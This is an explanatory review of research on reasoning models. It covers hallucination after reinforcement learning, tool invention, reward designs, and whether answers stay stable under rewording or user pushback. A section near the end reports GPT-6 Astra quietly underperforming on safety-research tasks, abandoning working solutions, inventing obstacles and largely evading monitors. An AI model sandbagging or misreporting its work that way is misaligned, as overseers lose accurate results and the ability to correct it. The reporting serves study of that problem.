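This argument predicts the direction of the pressure but not its size. Most RLVR questions come from mathematics and programming, where a model may rarely decline to answer even before the training. The training might still affect how the model responds to factual questions, because it trains the model to treat every question as answerable and always worth answering.

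### Two OpenAI models on questions about people

Concern about the problem grew in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published a system card, its safety report on a new release, for o3 and o4-mini. It compared them with o1 on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was twice o1's, although o3 also gave more right answers:

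| Test and model | Right | False | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |

The last column assumes that both published figures are shares of all the questions, which is consistent with o3's SimpleQA figures adding up to 100 percent. If so, the remainder is mainly questions the model declined to answer. On PersonQA, o3 answered 92 percent of the questions and o1 answered 63 percent. That 29-point difference is made up of 12 points more right answers and 17 points more false ones, so o3 got only about two in five of the extra answers right.

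The usual reward encourages this. If only right answers count, o3 scores higher than o1, by 0.59 to 0.47. If each false answer also subtracts 1, o1 scores higher, by 0.31 to 0.26. OpenAI likewise noted that o3 makes more claims overall, and said that the cause needed more research.

The comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, since OpenAI trained both models with it on a large scale. The models also differ in ways the company hasn't published. Size matters too. The smaller o4-mini gave false answers to 48 percent of the PersonQA questions, which OpenAI attributed to the model's more limited knowledge of the world.

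### Different ways of training a reasoning model

Yao and colleagues looked for a pattern by sorting reasoning models according to their training. Some had gone through both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, and reinforcement learning. Others had gone through only one of these. The researchers compared each model with a version that did not reason at length, using SimpleQA and TriviaQA. A selection of their results shows the pattern:

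| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | SimpleQA, comparison → reasoning model | TriviaQA, comparison → reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
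| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning only | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests. The three trained only by reinforcement learning became less accurate in five of six results, and all five trained only by fine-tuning had lower average accuracy across the two tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training sequence generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it.

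Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, though, which can fall without any increase in false statements. If a model starts declining questions it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same and it hallucinates less. If it also declines questions it could have answered, its accuracy falls while it makes fewer false statements. Accuracy also falls when a model doesn't finish its answers. This problem probably matters here, because the researchers found that models trained only by reinforcement learning more often got stuck in repetition or failed to give an answer that followed from their reasoning. Some of MiMo's 30-point drop on TriviaQA may therefore come from broken output rather than invented facts.

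The comparisons also test different things. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers switched one model's reasoning mode on and off, which tests the effect of writing more. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a finished product with further training of its own. The models with both kinds of training are mostly companies' main releases, whereas DAPO-Qwen-32B and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero are closer to experiments, so the first group may owe its better results partly to other data. That group's gains are also small. GLM's improvement of 0.6 points on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA could easily be due to chance, although its gain on the 17,944 questions in TriviaQA is much harder to explain that way.

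The most useful comparison is between DAPO-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, because both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Each lost accuracy, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, lost more on both tests. This agrees with the broader pattern, but it is only one pair of models.

Yao and colleagues also describe two patterns that lead to wrong answers. In flaw repetition, a model makes several attempts that are worded differently but follow the same mistaken idea, so it only appears to reconsider. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer doesn't match the reasoning before it, which makes any checking in that reasoning pointless. Both fall short of deliberate reasoning. The researchers found these patterns less often in models that had gone through both kinds of training.

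They found a similar split in calibration. In models with only one kind of training, the probability they assigned to an answer was a poorer guide to whether it was right. The researchers also tried to read the models' uncertainty from their internal activations and found that some of that information had been lost. If this is correct, telling such a model to decline when it is unsure may not help much, because it has a poorer basis for judging its own uncertainty.

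### The same models on different tests

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models on three tests and found that hallucination rates were much higher after reinforcement learning or after training on long chains of thought. One pair was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for which Yao and colleagues had found an improvement.

The two studies tested different abilities. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mainly test whether a model can recall a fact. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA, which they scored in a similar way. Their third test, part of HaluEval, gives the model a question with two candidate answers and asks which is correct. R1 could well recall more facts than V3 and still be worse at rejecting a plausible falsehood. A model's "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

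Li and Ng then read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from a wrong step in R1's reasoning. The reasoning text can therefore introduce mistakes as well as catch them, which is less surprising if the training never scored the steps. However, only two of the six pairs included a reasoning model trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four reasoning models learned by imitating R1's outputs.

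They also offer three mathematical reasons why a reward of 1 or 0 should cause hallucination. The first is that learning becomes unstable when right answers are rare. If an output is right with probability p, their formula makes the variance of the learning signal proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches zero. But the variance relative to the square of the average signal, (1 − p)/p, grows. It is 1 when half the outputs are right and 99 when one in a hundred is. A model that rarely succeeds therefore gets a very noisy signal, but noise alone doesn't explain why it would make more errors than before.

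The second reason is that a model has to keep its outputs varied to find right answers, and varied outputs include more false ones. That is plausible early in training, but Yue and colleagues' results suggest that trained models end up with less varied answers than their base models. The third is that a model completely certain of a wrong answer never produces a right one, so it gets no signal to change. This explains how a false belief can survive training, but not how training creates one. The guessing incentive is a simpler explanation for an increase in hallucination, at least on tests that let a model decline to answer, though it doesn't apply when the model must choose between two answers.

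### Invented tools

The best-controlled evidence concerns a narrower kind of hallucination. Developers often list tools in a model's prompt, meaning programs it can call, such as a calculator or a weather service. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models say when they lack the tool they need. The researchers wrote requests for 296 tools that no model could fulfil from memory. They gave models these requests both with no tools and with only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged whether each response had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

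The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to use tools and tested it every 100 steps. As the model got better at the training task, it invented and misused tools more often. They then repeated the training using only GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that involve no tools. The model's math accuracy rose during the run, and so did both kinds of tool hallucination.

The second run matters more, because practice at calling tools can't explain its result. The result fits the idea that rewarding answers to solvable problems makes a model less likely to say it can't do something. But a model's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to what is rewarded, as Shao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards showed. Repeating the GSM8K run with random rewards would help separate these explanations.

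Yin and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of writing out reasoning. They trained two copies of the model with the same tool tasks, rewards and settings, but required only one copy to reason before acting:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
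| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

They conclude that the reasoning step accounts for most of the increase. The difference is large, but the copy that reasoned also learned the task much better, with its score rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other copy. Perhaps any model that learned to use tools that well would also have started using them when it shouldn't. A fairer comparison would measure how often the reasoning copy hallucinated at an earlier checkpoint, when its score was about 0.28.

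General damage to the model doesn't explain why it became much worse at noticing when it had no tools. After training with reasoning, its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5 percent.

The prompts may have made the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use. In the setting without tools, the requests named the missing tool, such as "get_restaurant_address". A model that went along with the request was partly accepting the user's false premise, though this doesn't justify inventing a result. In the other setting, the instructions told reasoning models to think and then call a function, which did little to encourage them to reply that no function fit.

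Switching on the reasoning mode of a finished model had smaller effects. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 4.1 to 5.4 percent without tools, or about four more requests out of 296, and from 36.2 to 56.8 percent with an irrelevant tool. For Qwen3-32B, it rose by about four points in both settings. When no tools were available, even with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B invented them far less often than the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did before any reasoning training. Alibaba's other changes between the two generations evidently mattered more in that setting than whether the model reasoned.

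Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model trained on GSM8K. Its activations stayed close to the original model's on mathematics problems but changed considerably more on tool requests. This might mean that the training disrupted how the model handles tools, or equally that activations shift more on any input the training didn't cover. The researchers could check the second explanation by including requests unrelated to either tools or mathematics.

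### Rewarding facts, refusals and honest confidence

The reward may be part of the problem, so Li and Ng propose a method that also scores each sentence of the reasoning. For each training question they supply evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia, and a language model compares every sentence with it. A sentence gets 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise, so a remark like "Wait" gets 0. The method adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for the final answer.

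Li and Ng also change which parts of an output the training strengthens. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Li and Ng reverse the sign of the advantage for any sentence in a successful output that the evidence contradicts, so the training makes that sentence less likely even though the answer was right. They also strengthen sentences in a failed output that the evidence supports. They report that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less and did better at mathematics with this method.

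The reward still does little to discourage guessing when the reasoning is long. Suppose a model writes eight sentences, one of which contains the guess, and the evidence is neutral about the rest. A right guess scores 1 + 1/8 and a wrong one scores -1/8, so guessing has a higher expected reward than a reply that scores 0 whenever the guess has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. With 50 sentences, that threshold falls to about 2 percent. The method also needs reliable evidence for every question, which is one reason developers prefer problems where a program only has to check the answer.

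Yin and colleagues tried to reduce their model's hallucinations after reinforcement learning. Instructing it in the prompt not to use tools it didn't have lowered the hallucination rate without tools only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, worked much better. In the preferred responses, the model admitted when a tool was missing and used the tool when it was available. The rate fell to 55.8 percent, still above the 34.8 percent measured before reinforcement learning. However, the score on tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, which erased nearly half of the gain from reinforcement learning.

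Yin and colleagues say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably" makes the model less useful, but one repair applied to one 7-billion-weight model can't establish that. Rewarding honest refusals during reinforcement learning might reduce usefulness less than trying to restore them afterwards, and Yin and colleagues call for training that covers calibration and abstention as well as ability.

One way to include calibration is to have the model state its confidence and to score that too. Meteorologists have long graded forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward becomes

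c − (q − c)²

If a model's guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, its average reward is 0.01 when it gives its confidence as 10 percent and −0.63 when it gives 90 percent. In general, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence equals the true probability p that the answer is right. Since p² increases with p, the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so rewarding honest confidence doesn't conflict with rewarding accuracy.

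This reward doesn't teach a model to decline, because a guess with honestly stated confidence never earns less than zero on average. Users can instead decide which answers to accept based on the model's stated confidence. A hospital could discard any answer below 95 percent, while someone writing quiz questions might accept 60 percent and look the answers up. The theory doesn't guarantee that calibration learned on mathematics will carry over to questions about people or events, so training would probably have to include factual questions, including some the model can't answer.

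### How much current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 open factual questions. The firm says models answer each question once, without tools. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of false answers among all responses that weren't correct, including those where the model declined to answer.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

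A rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. A model that knew 99 out of 100 answers and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100 percent, although only 1 percent of its answers were false. To get the share of all questions that received a false answer, the rate has to be multiplied by the share the model failed to answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which was right on 58 percent, this gives 0.42 × 0.11, or about 5 percent:

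| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

The figures for Claude are calculated from its overall score. In that score, Artificial Analysis rewards right answers, penalises false ones and does not penalise refusals, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 in the earlier table. Only Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy, so Astra presumably answered at least as many questions correctly as Opus 5.5. If so, Astra gave false answers to at most about a fifth of all the questions.

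The best choice of model depends on how harmful a false answer is. Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers of the three models in the table. With a penalty of 1 for each false answer, Carbon scores highest at 54, followed by Opus at 48 and Argon at 46. Argon becomes the best choice only when a false answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good.

These differences can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because all of these models reason before they answer and their developers don't publish enough about the training to show what each stage contributed. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that accuracy on these questions closely follows model size, and a less accurate model has more questions to guess or decline. The firm also ran Claude and the GPT models at maximum effort but the Gemini models at high.

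The test also changed in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Argon's rate was 15 percent on the old version and 4 percent on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51 to 50 percent. Comparing figures from before and after the change could therefore make an unchanged model appear to have improved.

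Comparisons within one company, on the older version, are a little more informative. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model in November 2025, but a hallucination rate of 88 percent. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower, which puts it at about 50 percent. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had reached 15 percent, with accuracy 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Google cut the rate by more than 70 points in under a year without giving up reasoning models, although we can't tell from the scores which changes in training were responsible.

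## Whether reasoning models give stable answers

Someone who has worked out an answer and checked it should give the same answer again the next day, even if the question comes in different words or a listener asks "Are you sure?" without offering a reason. Many people expect the same of reasoning models. Researchers test this in four ways, and one model can do well on some and badly on others:

- They ask the same question many times.
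- They reword the question without changing its meaning.
- They object to a correct answer and see whether the model gives it up.
- They keep the task the same but change its stated purpose.

A more accurate model can be less consistent. Suppose model A is asked ten questions repeatedly, never changes its answers, and gets six right. Model B has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. B is more accurate, but in two independent attempts at the same question, it will be right once and wrong once 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

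If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that one of two independent attempts succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Training that raises the success rate from 2 to 50 percent therefore raises this disagreement from about 4 to 50 percent, and further training that raises the success rate to 98 percent lowers it to about 4 again. Reinforcement learning could thus make answers less stable on problems the model is starting to solve and more stable on those it has mastered. Yue and colleagues found that trained models give less varied answers than their base models, which should also make repeated answers agree more often, including wrong ones.

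Several of the studies below turn reasoning on and off in a model that has already been trained, so they test the effect of writing more, not of reinforcement learning.

### The same question again

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, including mathematics, programming and sonnet writing. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88 percent of paired runs, so someone who ran each model only once could rank them in the wrong order.

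Whole-test scores vary much less than individual answers. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6 percent of the variation in scores on single questions. About 27 percent remained after the researchers allowed for the task, the model, the question and the number of tokens, and this remainder includes answers that change from run to run. Such changes mostly cancel out in a total. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Its total will typically be within about 4 points of 80, even though about a third of its answers will switch between right and wrong from one run to the next.

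The models with higher average scores generally varied less between runs. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average and the least variation, while DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 had the two lowest averages and the most variation. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't guarantee stable results, although these models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of that training.

Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to find the source of the variation. In their tests with GPT-4.1 Nano, the variation remained even when they set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. They suggest that the way providers batch requests may be one cause. Tiny numerical differences can change which token is ranked most likely, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

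The researchers also raised the effort setting on three models from minimal to high, with ten runs at each setting. The models wrote more, but neither their scores nor their consistency reliably improved. An estimate of the spread from only ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so this experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

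error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. For example, if the programs a model writes pass a particular test in 90 percent of attempts, the error is 0.10. The bias term is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so variance makes up 90 percent of the error. If the programs always fail the test, the error is 1 and all of it is bias. The researchers call variance's share of the error "incoherence". High incoherence means that a model's errors are inconsistent, not that they are frequent.

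One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on graduate-level science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so this alone doesn't show that length itself increases that share.

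Hägele and colleagues held difficulty constant by dividing the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were clearly less consistent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But this doesn't show that writing more causes inconsistency. An attempt may run longer because it started badly, just as changes of approach were more common in attempts that were already going wrong.

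Changing the reasoning budget is a better test, because the researcher rather than the model decides how much reasoning to allow. Larger budgets improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced the share of error due to inconsistency for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is therefore probably more a symptom of an unstable attempt than its cause. This result favours extra reasoning slightly more than the one in *ReasonBENCH*, but any gain in stability was small in both studies.

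Averaging several attempts helped much more. With o4-mini, averaging E attempts cut the variance to about 1/E of the original, as expected from statistics, and left the bias unchanged. A user can do the same by asking a question several times and taking the most common answer. This can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, and it helps little when a model acts in the world and can't undo its first attempt.

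### Reworded questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is worded differently. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question and discarded any that were too close to the original or seemed to change its meaning. People checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 percent had exactly the same meaning.

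The researchers tested six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, always choosing the most likely next token. Answers were graded as right, wrong or declined on the two factual tests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and as right or wrong on the two mathematics tests. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the paraphrases.

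| Qwen3 size | SimpleQA, off → on | TruthfulQA, off → on | GSM8K, off → on | MATH-500, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
| 4B | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8B | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
| 14B | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
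| 32B | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

Reasoning reduced mismatches at every model size on three of the tests. The average reduction was largest on MATH-500, where the mismatch rate fell by roughly half or more at every size. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the results with reasoning on cover fewer questions (275 instead of 388 for the 32-billion-weight model on TruthfulQA, for example).

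On SimpleQA, reasoning increased mismatches at four of the six model sizes. The models answered at most 5 percent of the questions correctly, so most of the changes must be between giving a wrong answer and declining. The formula for disagreement suggests why reasoning could increase mismatches. The 32-billion-weight model declined 28 percent of the questions without reasoning and 46 percent with it. Declining more often is more honest, but it also brings the model closer to an even split between guessing and declining, where small changes in wording matter most. The same formula correctly predicts the direction of the change at five of the six sizes.

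Even when reasoning helped, many answers depended on the wording of the question. With reasoning on, the largest model answered 81.8 percent of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, but only 69.8 percent correctly in every wording. Some of the changes in answers may come from paraphrases that altered a question's meaning. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge of whether the GSM8K paraphrases kept the original meaning, the largest model's mismatch rate without reasoning fell from 4.1 to 2.9 percent.

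The researchers also had models paraphrase a question before answering it. Most models then gave more right answers on SimpleQA, and the researchers present paraphrasing as a way to recover knowledge. But Qwen3-8B mostly stopped declining questions, so its wrong answers rose from 48.3 to 76.3 percent, while its right answers rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 percent.

### Why some answers change more easily than others

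Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that reasoning can move a model towards its more stable answers even when the reasoning contains little argument for them. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the manager. The model had to recommend honesty or deception, either immediately or after writing some sentences of deliberation.

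Models usually recommended honesty, and did so more often after deliberating. Recommendations to deceive were much more likely to change than recommendations to be honest when the researchers reworded the dilemma, drew a new response or added random noise to the model's activations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of the model's internal space, so a model that keeps writing tends to leave them.

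A simple calculation shows how this could work even if no sentence contains a good reason. Suppose that after each sentence, a model leaning towards deception has a 40 percent chance of switching to honesty, and a model leaning towards honesty has a 10 percent chance of switching to deception. A model that starts out leaning towards deception will favour honesty 40 percent of the time after one sentence, 75 percent after four, and almost 80 percent after many.

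The written deliberation was often a poor guide to the recommendation. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the recommendation from the deliberation, which was cut off before any text that revealed the decision. Its predictions were right about 97 percent of the time when the model being tested went on to recommend honesty, but only about 53 percent of the time when that model recommended deception.

The explanation in terms of regions remains a hypothesis, because the same asymmetry can appear whatever the model's internal space looks like. If a model recommends honesty 80 percent of the time on some dilemma, a new response will overturn 80 percent of its deceptive recommendations and only 20 percent of its honest ones. The results are also mainly about the effect of writing more, since most of the models in the main experiments were trained to follow instructions but not specifically for long reasoning.

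### Objections from the user

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they gave it eight challenges in random order, none of which contained evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, and a suggestion of a particular wrong answer.

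The researchers compared the models with GPT-4o using a weighted score. Each round counts less than half as much as the one before, so a model that gives way early can't make up for it later. The effect size in the last column is the difference in average score divided by the typical spread between questions. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Model | Correct first answers | Share given up at least once | Effect size against GPT-4o |
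|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 6% | 0.31 |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 7% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13% | 0.25 |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 14% | 0.40 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 640 | 16% | 0.21 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 20% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40% | 0.12 |
| Claude-4.5 | 664 | 52% | no significant difference |

Eight of the nine models did better than GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues take as support for the view that reasoning makes a model's answers more stable. But GPT-4o is older and differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison what made the newer models steadier. The reasoning models' results also range from 5 to 52 percent, so something other than the ability to reason at length must matter a great deal. One possibility is how a company trains its model to respond to a dissatisfied user.

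The researchers also report that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures. But they define these categories by the type of challenge, and the two cover five of the eight challenges. Their total also counts some failures twice, because it includes a separate category for models that keep changing their answers. Without that category, the share is 61 percent, close to the 62.5 percent expected if failures were spread evenly across the eight challenges.

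The test also challenges only correct answers. A model that never changed its answer would therefore get a perfect score, even though it would reject valid corrections. To measure good judgment, the test would have to challenge wrong answers too, and give the model valid reasons to reconsider some of them.

### When the reasoning holds and the reply gives way

The same three researchers ran a better-controlled comparison in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), using Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and off. On the general questions from their earlier study, the model's flip rate under eight rounds of pressure was 12.0 percent with reasoning on and 30.1 percent with it off. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the rates were 17.5 and 37.1 percent. Both modes use the same weights, so this comparison is much stronger evidence than the one with GPT-4o that writing out reasoning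 helps a model keep a correct answer.

In about half of the first flips, however, the model's reasoning still reached the right answer. One question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again and concluded that its original answer, C, was correct, but then told the user that the answer was D. GPT-4o separately checked 100 such cases and found the same conclusion in the reasoning in 86, a different one in 1, and no clear conclusion in 13.

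Li and colleagues argue that the reasoning channel creates this gap, because with reasoning off the text still supported the right answer at only 13 to 15 percent of first flips. Multiplying these shares by the flip rates gives a different emphasis:

| Test and mode | All flips | Reasoning still right | Other flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, reasoning off | 30% | 4% | 26% |
| General questions, reasoning on | 12% | 6% | 6% |
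| MMLU-Pro, reasoning off | 37% | 5% | 32% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning on | 18% | 9% | 9% |

With reasoning, flips in which the text changed along with the answer became much less common, while flips in which only the answer changed became slightly more common. The share of mismatched replies therefore rose mostly because there were fewer flips of the first kind.

These replies are further cases of the think-answer mismatch that Yao and colleagues described. Li and colleagues found that in 84 percent of these cases, the right letter was the most likely choice immediately after the reasoning ended, so the error must usually arise while the model is writing its reply to the user. When they tried to fix the error by having the model rewrite its reply to match its reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the general questions, possibly because the reasoning contains the user's wrong answer as well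 as the right one.

### The language of the answer

Reasoning models can also follow an instruction less closely as a task gets harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered in Bengali on 98.1 percent of the easiest Bengali problems, but on only 0.5 percent at the next level of difficulty. Its accuracy rose slightly between the two levels, from 47.5 to 50.9 percent. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5 to 35.7 percent as the model stopped using Swahili. Switching to a language it knew better probably helped it solve the problems, although the levels also differ in the kind of mathematics. A reward for correct answers would favour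 the switch, and DeepSeek had to add a separate reward to keep R1's reasoning in one language.

Inconsistent answers are a problem with particular models, not an unavoidable result of reasoning. At the hardest level, Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell below 90 percent consistency in its answers in six of the eight languages, while the version without reasoning training fell below that level in only one. Qwen3-30B-Thinking stayed at or above 90 percent in all eight. It never reasoned in Arabic when given Arabic problems but still reliably answered in Arabic, which is a reasonable compromise for most users. Shafique and Marchisio tested only fairly small open models, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

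### The stated purpose of a task

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of instability in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as AI capabilities research, but only about 10 percent on matched tasks framed as safety research. Its responses on the safety tasks didn't mention the worse performance. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

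This drop is closer to what Hägele and colleagues call bias than to the random variation that repeated runs reveal, because the framing pushes the results in one direction and averaging many attempts would not remove the effect. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and the company said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. A model may be reasoning well when it weighs a task's purpose and declines it, but quietly doing worse work gives the user a false result.

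OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already warned that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chains of thought, based mainly on tests that instructed them to do so. The size of the gap in ordinary use is also uncertain, because Astra may behave differently when it detects a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that references to being evaluated appear much more often in Astra's chains of thought than in those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

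OpenAI tracked the gap between the two framings during reinforcement learning, and it grew as training went on. This is more direct evidence about the training than comparisons that switch reasoning on and off, but OpenAI did not find exactly what in the training was responsible. Training a model to reason doesn't always produce a gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a reasoning model, showed essentially none. Finding the cause would require repeating part of Astra's training with different tasks or rewards and measuring the gap again.

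## Reasoning tests taken from psychology

Dual-process theory grew out of experiments on people, so researchers have given language models the same kinds of task: trick problems, sentences that readers tend to misunderstand, and shop pages designed to steer a choice. Some of the models' results resemble those of people. But the same score or delay can have a different cause in a model than in a person, and the tests don't measure reflection perfectly even in people.

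### Trick problems with the steps blocked

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) reports the best-known early results. The researchers tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, before reasoning models existed. The three original Cognitive Reflection Test problems were probably in the training data, so they prepared 150 new ones of the same three types. A third resembled the bat-and-ball problem. Another third were about rates of work, such as how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. The rest involved doubling. For example, if a bat colony doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days, but the tempting answer is 30.

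| Who answered | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models mostly gave nonsensical answers. The tempting error became common only in models large enough to follow the question, and GPT-3 made it more often than people did. Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt cut GPT-3's rate of tempting errors from 80 to 29 percent, but its rate of correct answers rose only to 28 percent because much of the algebra was wrong.

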